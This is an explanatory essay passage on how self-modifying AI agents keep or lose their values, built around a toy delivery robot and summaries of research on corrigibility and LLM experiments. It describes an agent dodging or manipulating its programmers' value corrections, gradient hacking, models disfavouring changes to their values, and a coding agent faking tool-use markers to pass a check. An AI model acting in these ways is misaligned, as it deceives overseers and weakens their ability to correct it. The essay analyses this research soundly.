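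A series of such changes can ruin the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their utility functions to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree because they calculate that the extra thumbtacks gained through peace would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first AI now wants to destroy paperclips, even though it approved each change by the utility function it had at the time.

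The agent could have protected itself by adding a clause to its first change that forbade any later change that was a loss by its original function. But this would make it a less attractive ally, since the thumbtack maker might worry about how firmly the new values were in place. The agent would do better still if it could pretend to change, or hide a program that later restored its old goal. Other agents will look for such tricks, and so will the changed agent itself, because it no longer wants its old goal back.

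### Refining values without replacing them

A realistic agent wants to stop any learning that changes its utility function. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that an agent can still expect to gain by working out its values in more detail. Their agent hasn't considered every option fully. It values an act $A$ as a whole, but it could divide $A$ into two more specific acts and decide how much it values each.

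In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, sharing seems no better to either of them than fighting for the whole fruit. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Sharing the orange" could therefore mean giving each the part they want, which suits them both, or the reverse, which suits neither.

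The theorem needs two conditions. The first is a reflection principle: the agent's present utility for $A$ must equal the utility it expects $A$ to have after it has thought more carefully. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities it will give to the two specific acts, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities it will give them, then

$$U_0(A)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{p_1u_1+p_2u_2}{p_1+p_2}\right].$$

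The second condition is that the agent is uncertain about the result, in the sense that it assigns zero probability to the two acts turning out exactly equal in value. If $A$ is one of its best options, the expected value of its best option is then strictly higher after refinement than before. This is because the agent can now choose the better of the two acts instead of accepting their weighted average, which is always lower than the better act's value when the two values are unequal.

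For example, the delivery robot scores the paved path at 10. It then notices that the path splits into a branch by the pond and a branch by the road. It expects one to be worth 12 and the other 8, but doesn't yet know which. The average is still 10, but once the robot works out which is better, it can take that branch and get 12. If thinking carries a penalty, London and Mohseni show that the agent should continue as long as the next refinement gains at least as much as the penalty takes away. Suppose successive refinements would gain 2, 1 and 0.5, and each carries a penalty of 0.8. The robot should make two of them, for a net gain of 1.4.

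London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from experiences that transform what a person cares about. Refinement makes an agent's existing commitments more precise. In the robot's case, the reflection principle can be used to tell them apart. The robot knows in advance that rewrite B would raise the lawn's score. The lawn's present score therefore doesn't equal the score the robot expects it to have after the rewrite, so B isn't a refinement.

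This also explains how the theorem can be compatible with goal preservation. Everitt and colleagues' agents already have a utility for every possible history, so any change to their utilities is a replacement rather than a refinement. An agent with a less complete utility function can fill in the gaps while keeping the overall judgements it has already made.

However, the gain is still measured by the later scores, which the hedonistic agent uses to judge its own success. The reflection principle prevents the agent from profiting by inflating its scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the new scores reflect anything the agent has learned. Suppose the robot tossed a coin to decide which branch of the path to score at 12 and which at 8. The average score would stay at 10 and the robot would expect to end up with a 12, yet it would have learned nothing about ponds or roads. The robot can count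 the 12 as a real improvement only if it believes that its later judgement will be better informed than its present one, not just different.

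## What survives when the two parts disagree about the rewrite

In the table of rewrites, the delivery robot ignored its scores when it delivered parcels but obeyed them when it edited itself. Nothing about the robot guarantees this. The selector produces all of the agent's actions, including rewrites. The evaluator can score A above B, but those scores affect what happens only if the selector responds to them.

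Suppose the robot can edit itself every night at its depot. Each night, its selector makes rewrite A with probability 0.2 and rewrite B with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the robot unchanged. After rewrite A, the robot always takes the path. Rewrite B raises the lawn's score to 12 and, to keep the calculation simple, also removes the one trip in ten on which the robot still takes the path. Either rewrite ends the disagreement, and the robot then stops editing itself.

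A can happen on the first night, on the second after one night without a change, and so on. The probability that A ends the disagreement is therefore

$$0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.7^2 \times 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The robot makes its rewrite after 3.3 nights on average, and the chance that its two parts still disagree after ten nights is about 3%.

This calculation doesn't use the robot's scores. If the path scored 1,000 instead of 10 and the selector's tendencies stayed the same, A would still win two times in three. If the selector made A with probability 0.05, B would win two times in three, even though the evaluator would prefer A as much as before.

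The evaluator might have influenced these probabilities earlier by training the selector to make edits that raise its scores. But training works best on actions the robot repeats, and it makes this rewrite only once. If it makes rewrite B, it will judge the result by the new scores, which give the lawn 12, so the old evaluator can't correct the mistake.

The selector's tendencies also conflict. On the road, the robot chooses the lawn nine times out of ten, but at the depot it is twice as likely to remove that habit as to make it permanent. An economist would infer one preference from its trips and another from its edits. As with the unwilling addict, anyone who infers values from actions needs a reason to give some actions more weight than others. An edit's effect on every later trip isn't enough of a reason, because a programming error would have the same reach.

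### Two successors that approve of themselves

After either rewrite, the robot has no reason to undo it. The table shows how each successor scores its own trip and the other's.

| Scores in use | Robot that always takes the path | Robot that always takes the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 10 | 4 |
| After B | 10 | 12 |

Yudkowsky (2016) calls a property a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom* when self-modifying AIs can differ in it and each wants to keep its own version. His main example is the choice of utility function. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want those people to die. By the same reasoning, a committed murderer would refuse a pill that turned him into Gandhi.

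*Reflective stability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, thinking as it does now, it finds it unacceptable to stop thinking that way. This is a stronger condition than approving of successors like itself. Suppose a robot accepted any successor whose trips it scored at 4 or more. It would accept an unchanged copy of itself, at 4.6, but also the successor produced by A, at 10, so it would approve of its present design without requiring successors to keep it.

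If we started with 300 identical robots, about 200 would end up always taking the path and about 100 always taking the lawn, and all of them would be reflectively stable. They would all have started with the same selector, evaluator and self-model, so whatever held their original values would have been the same in every robot. Unless those values left open which route to take, at least one group would have lost them, and we couldn't tell which from their reflective stability.

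The history of the rewrites doesn't settle which robots continue the original either. For ordinary software, records kept outside the program show which version came from which. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that such records aren't enough once a system can edit its evaluators and the tests by which it recognises itself. Which later system counts as the same one then depends on what someone outside treats as fixed. The robots that take the path are the continuation if we treat the score table as fixed, but the ones that take the lawn are if we treat the habit as fixed.

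Perrier also points out that the part that makes a modification must stay unchanged while making it. In the robot, this is whatever part of the selector carries out the edit. That explains why the selector has so much power over the result, but being able to change an agent's values is different from holding them.

### When the selector almost follows the evaluator

The delivery robot is an extreme case, because it usually acts against its scores. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) prove that an agent can get steadily worse even if its selector follows its evaluator almost perfectly. Such an agent is therefore not necessarily almost as safe as a perfectly rational one.

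Tětek and colleagues compare four imperfections using the model from the theorem about realistic agents, in which an agent's discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Three of the imperfections have a size $\varepsilon$, which means something different in each case, and the fourth is a discount factor that is too small. The table gives the limits they prove on how much an agent can lose, for $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, where the most it could lose is 10.

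| Imperfection | What is wrong | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | The agent's choice is worth up to 0.01 less than the best one | 0.01 at step 1, 0.68 at step 41, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utilities | Each utility is off by up to 0.01 | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities of what it will observe are off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 at every step |
| Impatience | The agent discounts the future too heavily | Depends on the two discount factors, but doesn't grow |

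Only the first limit grows with time. At step $t$ it is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Because the agent discounts the future, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. If the total loss from the agent's first choice is at most $\varepsilon$, then $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is also at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

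An agent can come close to losing this much. Suppose it earns 1 at each of the first 66 steps, adopting a new policy each time, and the 67th policy and all later ones earn nothing. At step 67, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned, a discounted total of 10. Discounted back to step 1, that loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error of 0.01.

In the comparison, an agent that can't modify itself never gets this bad, because its policy stays within 0.01 of the best in every situation. A self-modifying agent can replace that policy with one that has no such guarantee.

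Agents with wrong utilities or beliefs do better because they still choose perfectly by their own standards. They pass their mistakes on to their successors but reject any successor that would do worse according to their slightly mistaken view. Impatient agents are similar. If an agent has all four imperfections, its limit is the sum of the four separate limits, and only the part due to imperfect choice grows.

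This result weakens the case for looking only at the evaluator. The deteriorating agent's utility function can remain correct throughout. Someone who locates values in the evaluator has to say that the agent's values survived, even though none of its actions serve them any longer.

The limit is almost useless for the delivery robot. If we rescale its scores so that the path is worth 1 and the lawn 0.4, then with $\gamma$ = 0.9 the robot already loses 5.4 of an available 10. By the seventh trip, the limit reaches 10, the full amount available, so it no longer rules anything out.

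These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline this far. They assume the agent can make any rewrite at any time and that nobody can correct it. The limit also applies to an average over what the agent might observe, so an agent could accept a successor that behaves terribly after an observation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Losing 9 in that case would reduce its expected total by only 0.009.

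How much the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If later steps really matter less, it has lost very little, but if its designers added discounting only to make planning easier, they may care a great deal about step 67. Making the agent more patient helps, since with $\gamma$ = 0.99 the limit takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum. Telling the agent how large its errors are may not help, because, as Tětek and colleagues note, it could make the same errors when reasoning about them.

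### Whose preferences are the present ones?

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI will use its present preferences to decide what to prefer in future. If its preferences start out alien, they will therefore probably stay alien. Yudkowsky and Soares reject some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice flaws in its goals and repair them.

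People who learn that evolution selected them for spreading their genes would still rather love a few children than spend their lives in sperm or egg donor clinics. People judge possible changes to themselves by what they already care about.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast bad predictions with strange goals. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because better predictions would help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change its goal. When it examines itself, it sees that wanting the cheesecakes leads to more of them.

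Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might delete its curiosity, for example, unless it had grown fond of being curious, as people have. Their reason is that curiosity is a rough substitute for working out how much a piece of information is worth. Suppose the delivery robot can spend 1 point of effort checking an alley that has a 20% chance of containing a shortcut worth 10 points. The check is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point, so the robot should look. A robot that can do this calculation no longer needs an urge to look into alleys.

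But curiosity already pushes the AI towards some actions, so it could count among the present preferences that guide the rewrite. It doesn't in this example because another part of the AI judges curiosity to be a tool and controls the edit. "Present preferences" therefore means the evaluator's scores, perhaps with help from a self-model that represents what curiosity is for. If the selector made the edit without consulting those scores, the urge to investigate might survive while the careful calculation disappeared.

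Their main conclusion doesn't depend on which part controls the edit. The selector, the evaluator and the self-model may not contain what the designers wanted, so giving any of them control wouldn't by itself bring the AI's goals closer to human ones. But we need to know which part has control to predict which strange goals the AI will end up with.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect small differences to have large effects. They know people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had at about age six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought a few days later. The 300 robots show how this could happen even in a very simple agent, since they start out identical and the route each ends up preferring depends only on chance.

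People can also come to value their habits without deciding to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who drives to the grocery store only to buy groceries, but grows attached to the route after a hundred trips and feels sad to leave it behind. The person's evaluator has come to approve of what their selector was already doing, much as in rewrite B, except that nobody chose the change.

### One network or two

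Whether an actor and a critic really disagree about a rewrite may depend on how engineers built them. An agent that is still learning might want to keep its present habits. Actor-critic training uses the difference between an action's worth and what the critic expected. For the robot, this difference is 4 − 4.6 = −0.6 on the lawn and 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 on the path, so training would gradually remove the lawn habit. To keep it, the actor would need the critic to score the lawn higher.

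If the actor and critic are separate models, there is no obvious reason the critic would help the actor protect its habit. The critic learned to predict reward accurately, and an accurate critic will keep rating the lawn as worse than average. The actor would have to protect the habit another way, such as by avoiding situations in which training would weaken it.

If the two parts are copies of one model, they can still have different goals when each one's goal is about itself. Copies that both want parcels to arrive on time share a goal. If each wants to preserve itself, their goals differ, even though we would describe them in the same words. The copies might still cooperate, but they would need some way to coordinate.

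A third arrangement is a single network with two outputs, one for actions and one for scores. It may be more natural to think of this network as one agent that both acts and evaluates. Such an agent could in principle report false scores to protect its habits from training, which researchers call gradient hacking. This is speculative, and training would tend to correct the false score whenever it differed from the reward, so the agent would have to keep counteracting that correction.

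A shared network also makes the robot's three rewrites harder to carry out separately. Rewrite A is supposed to change the selector and leave the scores alone, but if both depend on the same weights, training the robot to take the path may also change how it scores the lawn. In that case, there may be no rewrite that changes one part and preserves the other exactly.

### What the robot keeps doing when its thinking changes

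We could also study what an agent is committed to without first deciding which part holds its values. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a test for this in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He asks when people could hold an AI system responsible for its actions, and he doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs and desires from inside such systems.

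The tester picks a goal and then changes the system's constraints, the features that make the goal harder to achieve, such as a small memory or a slow processor. A system committed to the goal will change its way of thinking to whatever now works best. For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that looks five moves ahead and poor for one that can look fifty. If the program gets more computing power but keeps the old rule, it fails the test of commitment to winning at chess.

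Commitments vary in strength. One vegan might eat meat when a restaurant has nothing else, while another holds out until close to starvation. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another only if it fails under some of the conditions that defeat the other and under no additional ones, so we can't always rank two people's commitments. For example, someone who eats meat only when hungry is neither more nor less committed than someone who eats it only to be polite.

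The test can also separate a weak commitment from a commitment to a more limited goal. Two vegetarians might both eat meat on a desert island, though only one of them thinks it wrong. A drug that gave them more determination might stop that person, but it wouldn't stop the other, who had always made an exception for survival.

This suggests a way to interpret the delivery robot's trips down the path. If we give the robot a faster processor and it then takes the path every time, crossing the lawn was probably a mistake, but if it then crosses the lawn every time, the trips down the path probably were. This test adds to what we can learn from the original policy because it shows how the policy changes when the robot has more computing power. Someone could still explain either result with any values by inventing a suitable planner, but the planner's biases would have to account for the change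 in computing power.

We can test the nightly rewrites in a similar way. Suppose an engineer restores the old program after every rewrite and blocks the editing method the robot just used. A robot committed to the path would find another way to make A. The robot with the probabilities given earlier would make A about twice as often as B, however many times the engineer restored the old program, and this pattern would be poor evidence of a commitment to either.

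The test has a drawback: the tester chooses the goal, and a system may pass the test for many goals at once. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster that orders its own bread has a weak commitment to making toast, and that even a stream finding its way downhill might have something similar. He also says that a system that recycles only to deceive people is committed to recycling, as a step towards deceiving them. So the test can also detect goals that are only means to other goals. A robot that always found its way back to the lawn might want to be on grass or might be looking for the shortest way home.

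### Inspecting and correcting the agent

Designers should first inspect whatever produces the agent's edits, to find out which rewrites it proposes, which it carries out, and whether it consults the evaluator first. The delivery robot's score table would show that A is better, but not that B has a one-in-three chance of happening. If the selector uses the evaluator, designers would have to inspect that too, because the evaluator's mistakes would then shape the successor.

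Correcting only the evaluator has no effect on an agent that acts on a trained policy and no longer learns from the evaluator. Correcting only the selector may not last, because an evaluator that is still training it can bring the old behaviour back. Designers therefore need to be able to correct both, and to check afterwards that the agent's behaviour has changed.

An agent may also interfere with these corrections. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why this can happen even if designers build the agent to learn its values from people. In the paper's example, an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to cake being what it should value and 0.5 to death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts.

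Suppose it judges the future by its present values. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time. At present, a cake is worth 0.5 to it and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.$$

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. This way of judging the future protected the realistic agents from bad rewrites.

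The agent could instead judge each future by the values it would have learned there. Asking would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it would ask. But if it worked out beforehand that its programmers would say "cake", asking would be worth only 1, and it would again prefer not to know. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, predicting "cake" would make it eager to ask, since asking would be worth 3. Armstrong warns that such an agent might do harm to get the answer it wanted.

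It could also influence the answer by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or asking leading questions. In extreme cases, it might threaten people or take over the channel that carries their answers. Byrnes's agent might use similar methods against the process that edits its desires.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The agent must not be able to change, on average, how likely it thinks any set of values is to be correct. If it knows that its programmers will say "cake", it should already value cake. The rule is similar to the reflection principle that London and Mohseni use for refining values.

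Even this isn't enough. Suppose the agent knows it will be able to make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. If its programmers are going to tell it that the right option is the harder one, it will make only one, for a value of 1. Without that advice, it would make three of the easier thing, for a value of 1.5. The advice doesn't favour cake or death on average, so it satisfies the rule, but the agent still wants to avoid hearing it. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn, and he admits he doesn't know how to build such an agent.

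He also offers a more direct method, which compensates the agent for a change in its values. When the designers replace utility function $u$ with $v$, the agent's new utility is

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{change}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no change}],$$

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. Suppose the delivery robot expects 10 if its scores stay as they are and 12 by the new scores if the designers change them. The formula subtracts 12 and adds 10, so it expects 10 either way. It has nothing to gain by blocking the change or by encouraging it. Until the change it pursues only $u$, and afterwards only $v$.

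This agent doesn't resist correction, but it also doesn't protect its ability to be corrected. It might take apart the equipment that delivers the change if it needed the materials, or build other agents that can't be corrected. It would also accept any loss by its future values for a slight gain by its present ones. The compensation covers only changes its designers planned for, since they would want it to resist an edit by a thief.

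Armstrong's method changes the agent's utilities, so it works only if those utilities guide what the agent does. If the delivery robot locked its access panel out of habit whenever an engineer approached, adding compensation to its evaluator's utilities wouldn't stop it. The engineer would have to change the selector or keep control of the panel.

Controlling the edits from outside can help without changing either part. Suppose an engineer reviews the robot's proposed rewrites every night, approves every A, and blocks nine out of ten attempts at B. The chance that B gets through on a given night falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and A's chance of ending the disagreement rises from 67% to 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. But the engineer has to decide beforehand that A is the right rewrite, and one who favoured the lawn could use the same review to make B the more likely outcome.

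## What experiments on trained AI systems show

The delivery robot stores its selector and its scores separately, but they are harder to tell apart in a language model, a neural network that produces text. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to score answers. The reward model is an evaluator, but developers usually leave it out when they deploy the language model, much as an engineer can delete the critic from a trained agent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values.

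A language model can write an answer and then, given a different prompt, rate that answer as right or wrong. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats these as two modes of one agent, a generator and a validator. Asking the model what it values, in a third prompt, gives some evidence about its self-model.

Many of the experiments compare what one network does under different prompts, so a mismatch may come from the wording of the prompts. The model's verdicts are text it produces, so even the evidence about the part that evaluates actions comes through the part that chooses them. A model that is only answering questions can't change its own weights. Most of these experiments test whether the two parts disagree, and only the coding agents described at the end modify themselves.

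### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that seven language models stated with the actions they chose. The researchers combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 scenarios, and tested 56 values in each. In one task, the model rated how far it agreed with a value. In the other, it chose between two short descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers used eight differently worded prompts for each task and averaged the responses.

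The models' stated positions on a value conflicted with the actions they then chose in 14% (GPT-4o) to 19% (GPT-3.5-turbo) of the 7,392 cases. In these conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo nearly always rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4 more often endorsed a value and then chose the action that went against it.

Shen and colleagues' main measure makes the gap look larger. It is an F1 score, which in this case ignores every case where the model endorsed the value in both tasks:

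$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{rejected in both}}{2\times\text{rejected in both}+\text{conflicts}}.$$

Suppose two models each have 15 conflicts in 100 cases. If one model rejects the value in both tasks 20 times and the other does so 5 times, their F1 scores are 0.73 and 0.40, although they contradict themselves equally often. The real models' average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.56. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that F1 scores tend to be low when rejections are this rare, and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

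Some of these conflicts may not be real. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. A manager could do all of this without caring about power. In another scenario, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. Someone who values loyalty might do the same if they valued honesty more. Human reviewers judged 88% of a sample of the actions to be correct, but an action can express one value without showing that the agent lacks another.

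This experiment is relevant to the self-model and the selector, and gives some reason not to predict a model's choices from its stated values alone. But the "actions" were descriptions that the model selected, so a model that acts through tools might behave differently from both its stated values and its selections.

### A utility function fitted to choices

Mazeika and colleagues asked whether a model's preferences fit together well enough to form a utility function. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility with an average and a variance to each outcome. If two outcomes' averages differ by $d$ and their variances are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average with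 probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

$\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap into a probability. With a gap of 1 and two variances of 0.5 each, the probability is about 84%.

Larger models' answers fitted this pattern better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles like the one between Memphis, New York and Chicago. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.

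Economists can fit utilities to a shopper who never calculates anything, so a good fit doesn't show that the model contains an evaluator. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also trained simple linear formulas to predict the fitted utilities from the network's internal activity. In larger models these did nearly as well as the original fit, so the activity contains information about the utilities. But the network may not use this information when it chooses. To test that, we would need to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed.

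They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the other answers may be due to limited search. A prompt that asks a model to compare two paintings names both, but an open question requires the model to come up with the options. It may fail to name the one it would have ranked highest, like a planner that never proposes its best plan.

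The fitted utilities sometimes contradicted a model's statements about itself. If asked directly, GPT-4o might deny valuing people from one country above people from another, but its pairwise choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If those choices are evidence about its evaluator, its self-model was wrong. But the direct answer could be the better guide, and the pairwise choices could be a bias. The data alone don't show which reading is correct.

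Another of their results shows a risk in copying fitted utilities into a successor. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, and one starting situation leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. A model that values the starting situations only as means should give them utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, which disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. The fitted utilities can therefore include the value of means. A successor that treated them all as final goals could make the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe, stopping once it has achieved a means instead of going on to the end it was meant to serve.

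### Answers and the model's own verdicts

A more direct way to compare selector and evaluator is to have a model produce something and then judge it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) did this with 10 models in 3,951 trials, using questions from five existing benchmarks. In one failure, Google's Gemini 2.5 had to produce an example with certain attributes, gave one about soccer's six-yard line, and then rejected it because it lacked some of them. Models' agreement with themselves, corrected for chance, varied between models and between tests.

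A model that approved everything it wrote would agree with itself perfectly, even about its mistakes, so agreement doesn't show that a model is accurate. Testing only the answers a model produces also misses good answers that it would approve but never gives. *RankAlign* (2025) therefore argues that a generator and a validator should agree across the whole set of candidate answers.

The generator's and validator's probabilities don't need to match. Suppose we ask a model for a prime number below 10. Its generator could give each of the four correct answers a probability of 0.25, while its validator assigns each a probability of 1 of being correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* calls a model consistent if its generator gives a positive probability to every answer its validator accepts and to no others. If the delivery robot's evaluator treated crossing the lawn as a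 wrong answer and not just a worse route, the robot would fail this test even if it crossed the lawn only one time in ten.

*UQ* (2025) found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them. This suggests that the gap between the two abilities may widen as models improve, but the models were checking other models' answers, so the result doesn't measure whether a model's judgments agree with its own answers. A better answerer is also not always a better judge. OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at checking answers, but not at producing them.

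Verdicts on hard questions can still be poor. In one comparison, the *UQ* validator accepted 12% of a model's answers, while human reviewers accepted 4%. The reviewers therefore rejected at least two-thirds of the answers the validator accepted. The two agreed on 92% of all the answers, mainly because both rejected most of them.

These errors matter if developers train a model on its own verdicts. Suppose 60% of its answers are correct and its verdicts are right 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. If training uses only the answers it accepts, the proportion of correct ones among them is

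$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2}\approx0.86.$$

Training on these answers could improve the generator. But if the model accepted everything it wrote, the proportion would stay at 60%, and training would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* motivates consistency training with the intuition that more consistent models will be more accurate. That depends on how good the verdicts are.

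Training on fixed verdicts resembles rewrite A, because it moves the selector towards the evaluator. In a shared network, however, the training may also change the verdicts, and the gap between selector and evaluator could close because the model has become more lenient. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare the old and new verdicts on the same answers and check both against the truth. Because the developers choose how training modifies the model, the result doesn't show which rewrite the model would have chosen.

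### Would a model accept different preferences?

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for two risk factors that could lead a model to drop the aim its designers gave it: a tendency to reconsider plans at the right moment, and preferences that the model would change if it examined them. An agent working on a long task has a series of plans, from its overall aim down to its present step. To do well, it has to notice when a step is failing and go back to a higher-level plan. Lucassen and colleagues worry that an agent that becomes very good at this might go all the way back to its overall aim and drop that too.

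In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the written reasoning at intervals and asked whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, as one would expect of an agent that changes its approach when reconsideration favours doing so. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The answers depended a good deal on how the researchers worded the question, and they had no principled way to choose the best wording.

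To test the second, the researchers used Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck. They drew 50 random sets of six cards, asked the models which card in each pair they would rather have, and looked for cycles. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers showed the models a cycle and asked whether they wanted to remove it, GPT-4 always did, under all six wordings, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

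Lucassen and colleagues conclude that preference instability, meaning a readiness to change a preference after examining it, increased with scale and capability. But GPT-4's preferences contained fewer of the cycles that might need changing, so by that measure they were more stable. Lucassen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret this. More advanced models might be approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct them, or they might be moving toward resisting correction.

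The test also concerned means rather than goals, since a Dominion player wants a card because it will help them win. A model that removes a cycle in preferences among cards is improving its strategy, which doesn't show that it would abandon the goal of winning. The model was also only asked about self-modification, and its answer didn't change anything. Only two models were tested, so the difference between them may reflect something other than scale.

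Mazeika and colleagues later compared many more models and found the same decline in cycles. They also tested whether models would accept a change to their values. They took pairs of outcomes whose utilities they had already estimated, and for each pair described a future in which the model's preference had reversed. The severity of a reversal is the difference between the two utilities, so reversing a preference between outcomes worth 3 and 1 has a severity of 2. For each model, they measured the correlation between the severity of a reversal and the utility the model gave to that future. The correlation became more negative as models got larger.

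We would expect these answers from an agent that uses the realistic value function from the formal results. But a model could also give them because it learned from text in which many people hate the idea of losing their deepest commitments. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models actively resist changes to their values. To test for such resistance, researchers would have to give a model some way to influence its own training, then compare how it behaves when it expects training to change its values with how it behaves when it doesn't.

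GPT-4's willingness to edit its preferences is compatible with the later study's finding that larger models were less willing to have theirs changed. Removing a cycle makes preferences more consistent, while a reversal replaces them. Omohundro's argument predicts that a capable agent will do the first and avoid the second. However, both experiments are evidence about how models evaluate changes and describe what they want, not about which rewrites their selectors would carry out.

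### Agents that rewrite their code

A coding agent usually consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory. The agent can modify itself by editing that program. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts an agent's improvement to a piece of code as a change to itself only if the change lasts and affects how the agent solves later tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests each rewrite of its code instead of proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with one coding agent, which produces an altered version of its own code. The system scores the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive, from which it chooses the agents that will produce the next versions. On one set of programming problems, this raised the proportion solved from 14% to 31% without changing the language model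 inside the agent.

In this system, the agent's selector writes the edits, and an evaluator outside the agent influences which edited versions are used to produce later ones, much like the engineer who reviews the delivery robot's nightly rewrites. A successful run shows that the agent can modify itself in ways that score well, but not that it wanted a high score, because the selection would favour high-scoring versions whatever the agent was trying to do.

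*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) also describes an attempt to stop an agent from pretending to use its tools. The researchers added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool, so markers in the model's text meant it was imitating tool use. One altered version of the agent scored highly on this check without solving the problem, even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from it. This kind of cheating was more frequent when they didn't hide the code. So hiding an evaluator from the part that makes the edits reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it.

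In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of the agent editable. In the original machine, a fixed procedure determines what kind of improvement the agent attempts. Their version combines a "task agent", which solves the problems, with a "meta agent", which rewrites both the task agent and itself. They tested it on programming, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot.

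Over 100 rounds, median accuracy on paper decisions across five runs rose from 0 to 71%, and the median score for robot rewards rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The initial 0 is misleading because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. When the researchers used the original meta agent for every edit, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21, so letting the system rewrite its meta agent made a difference.

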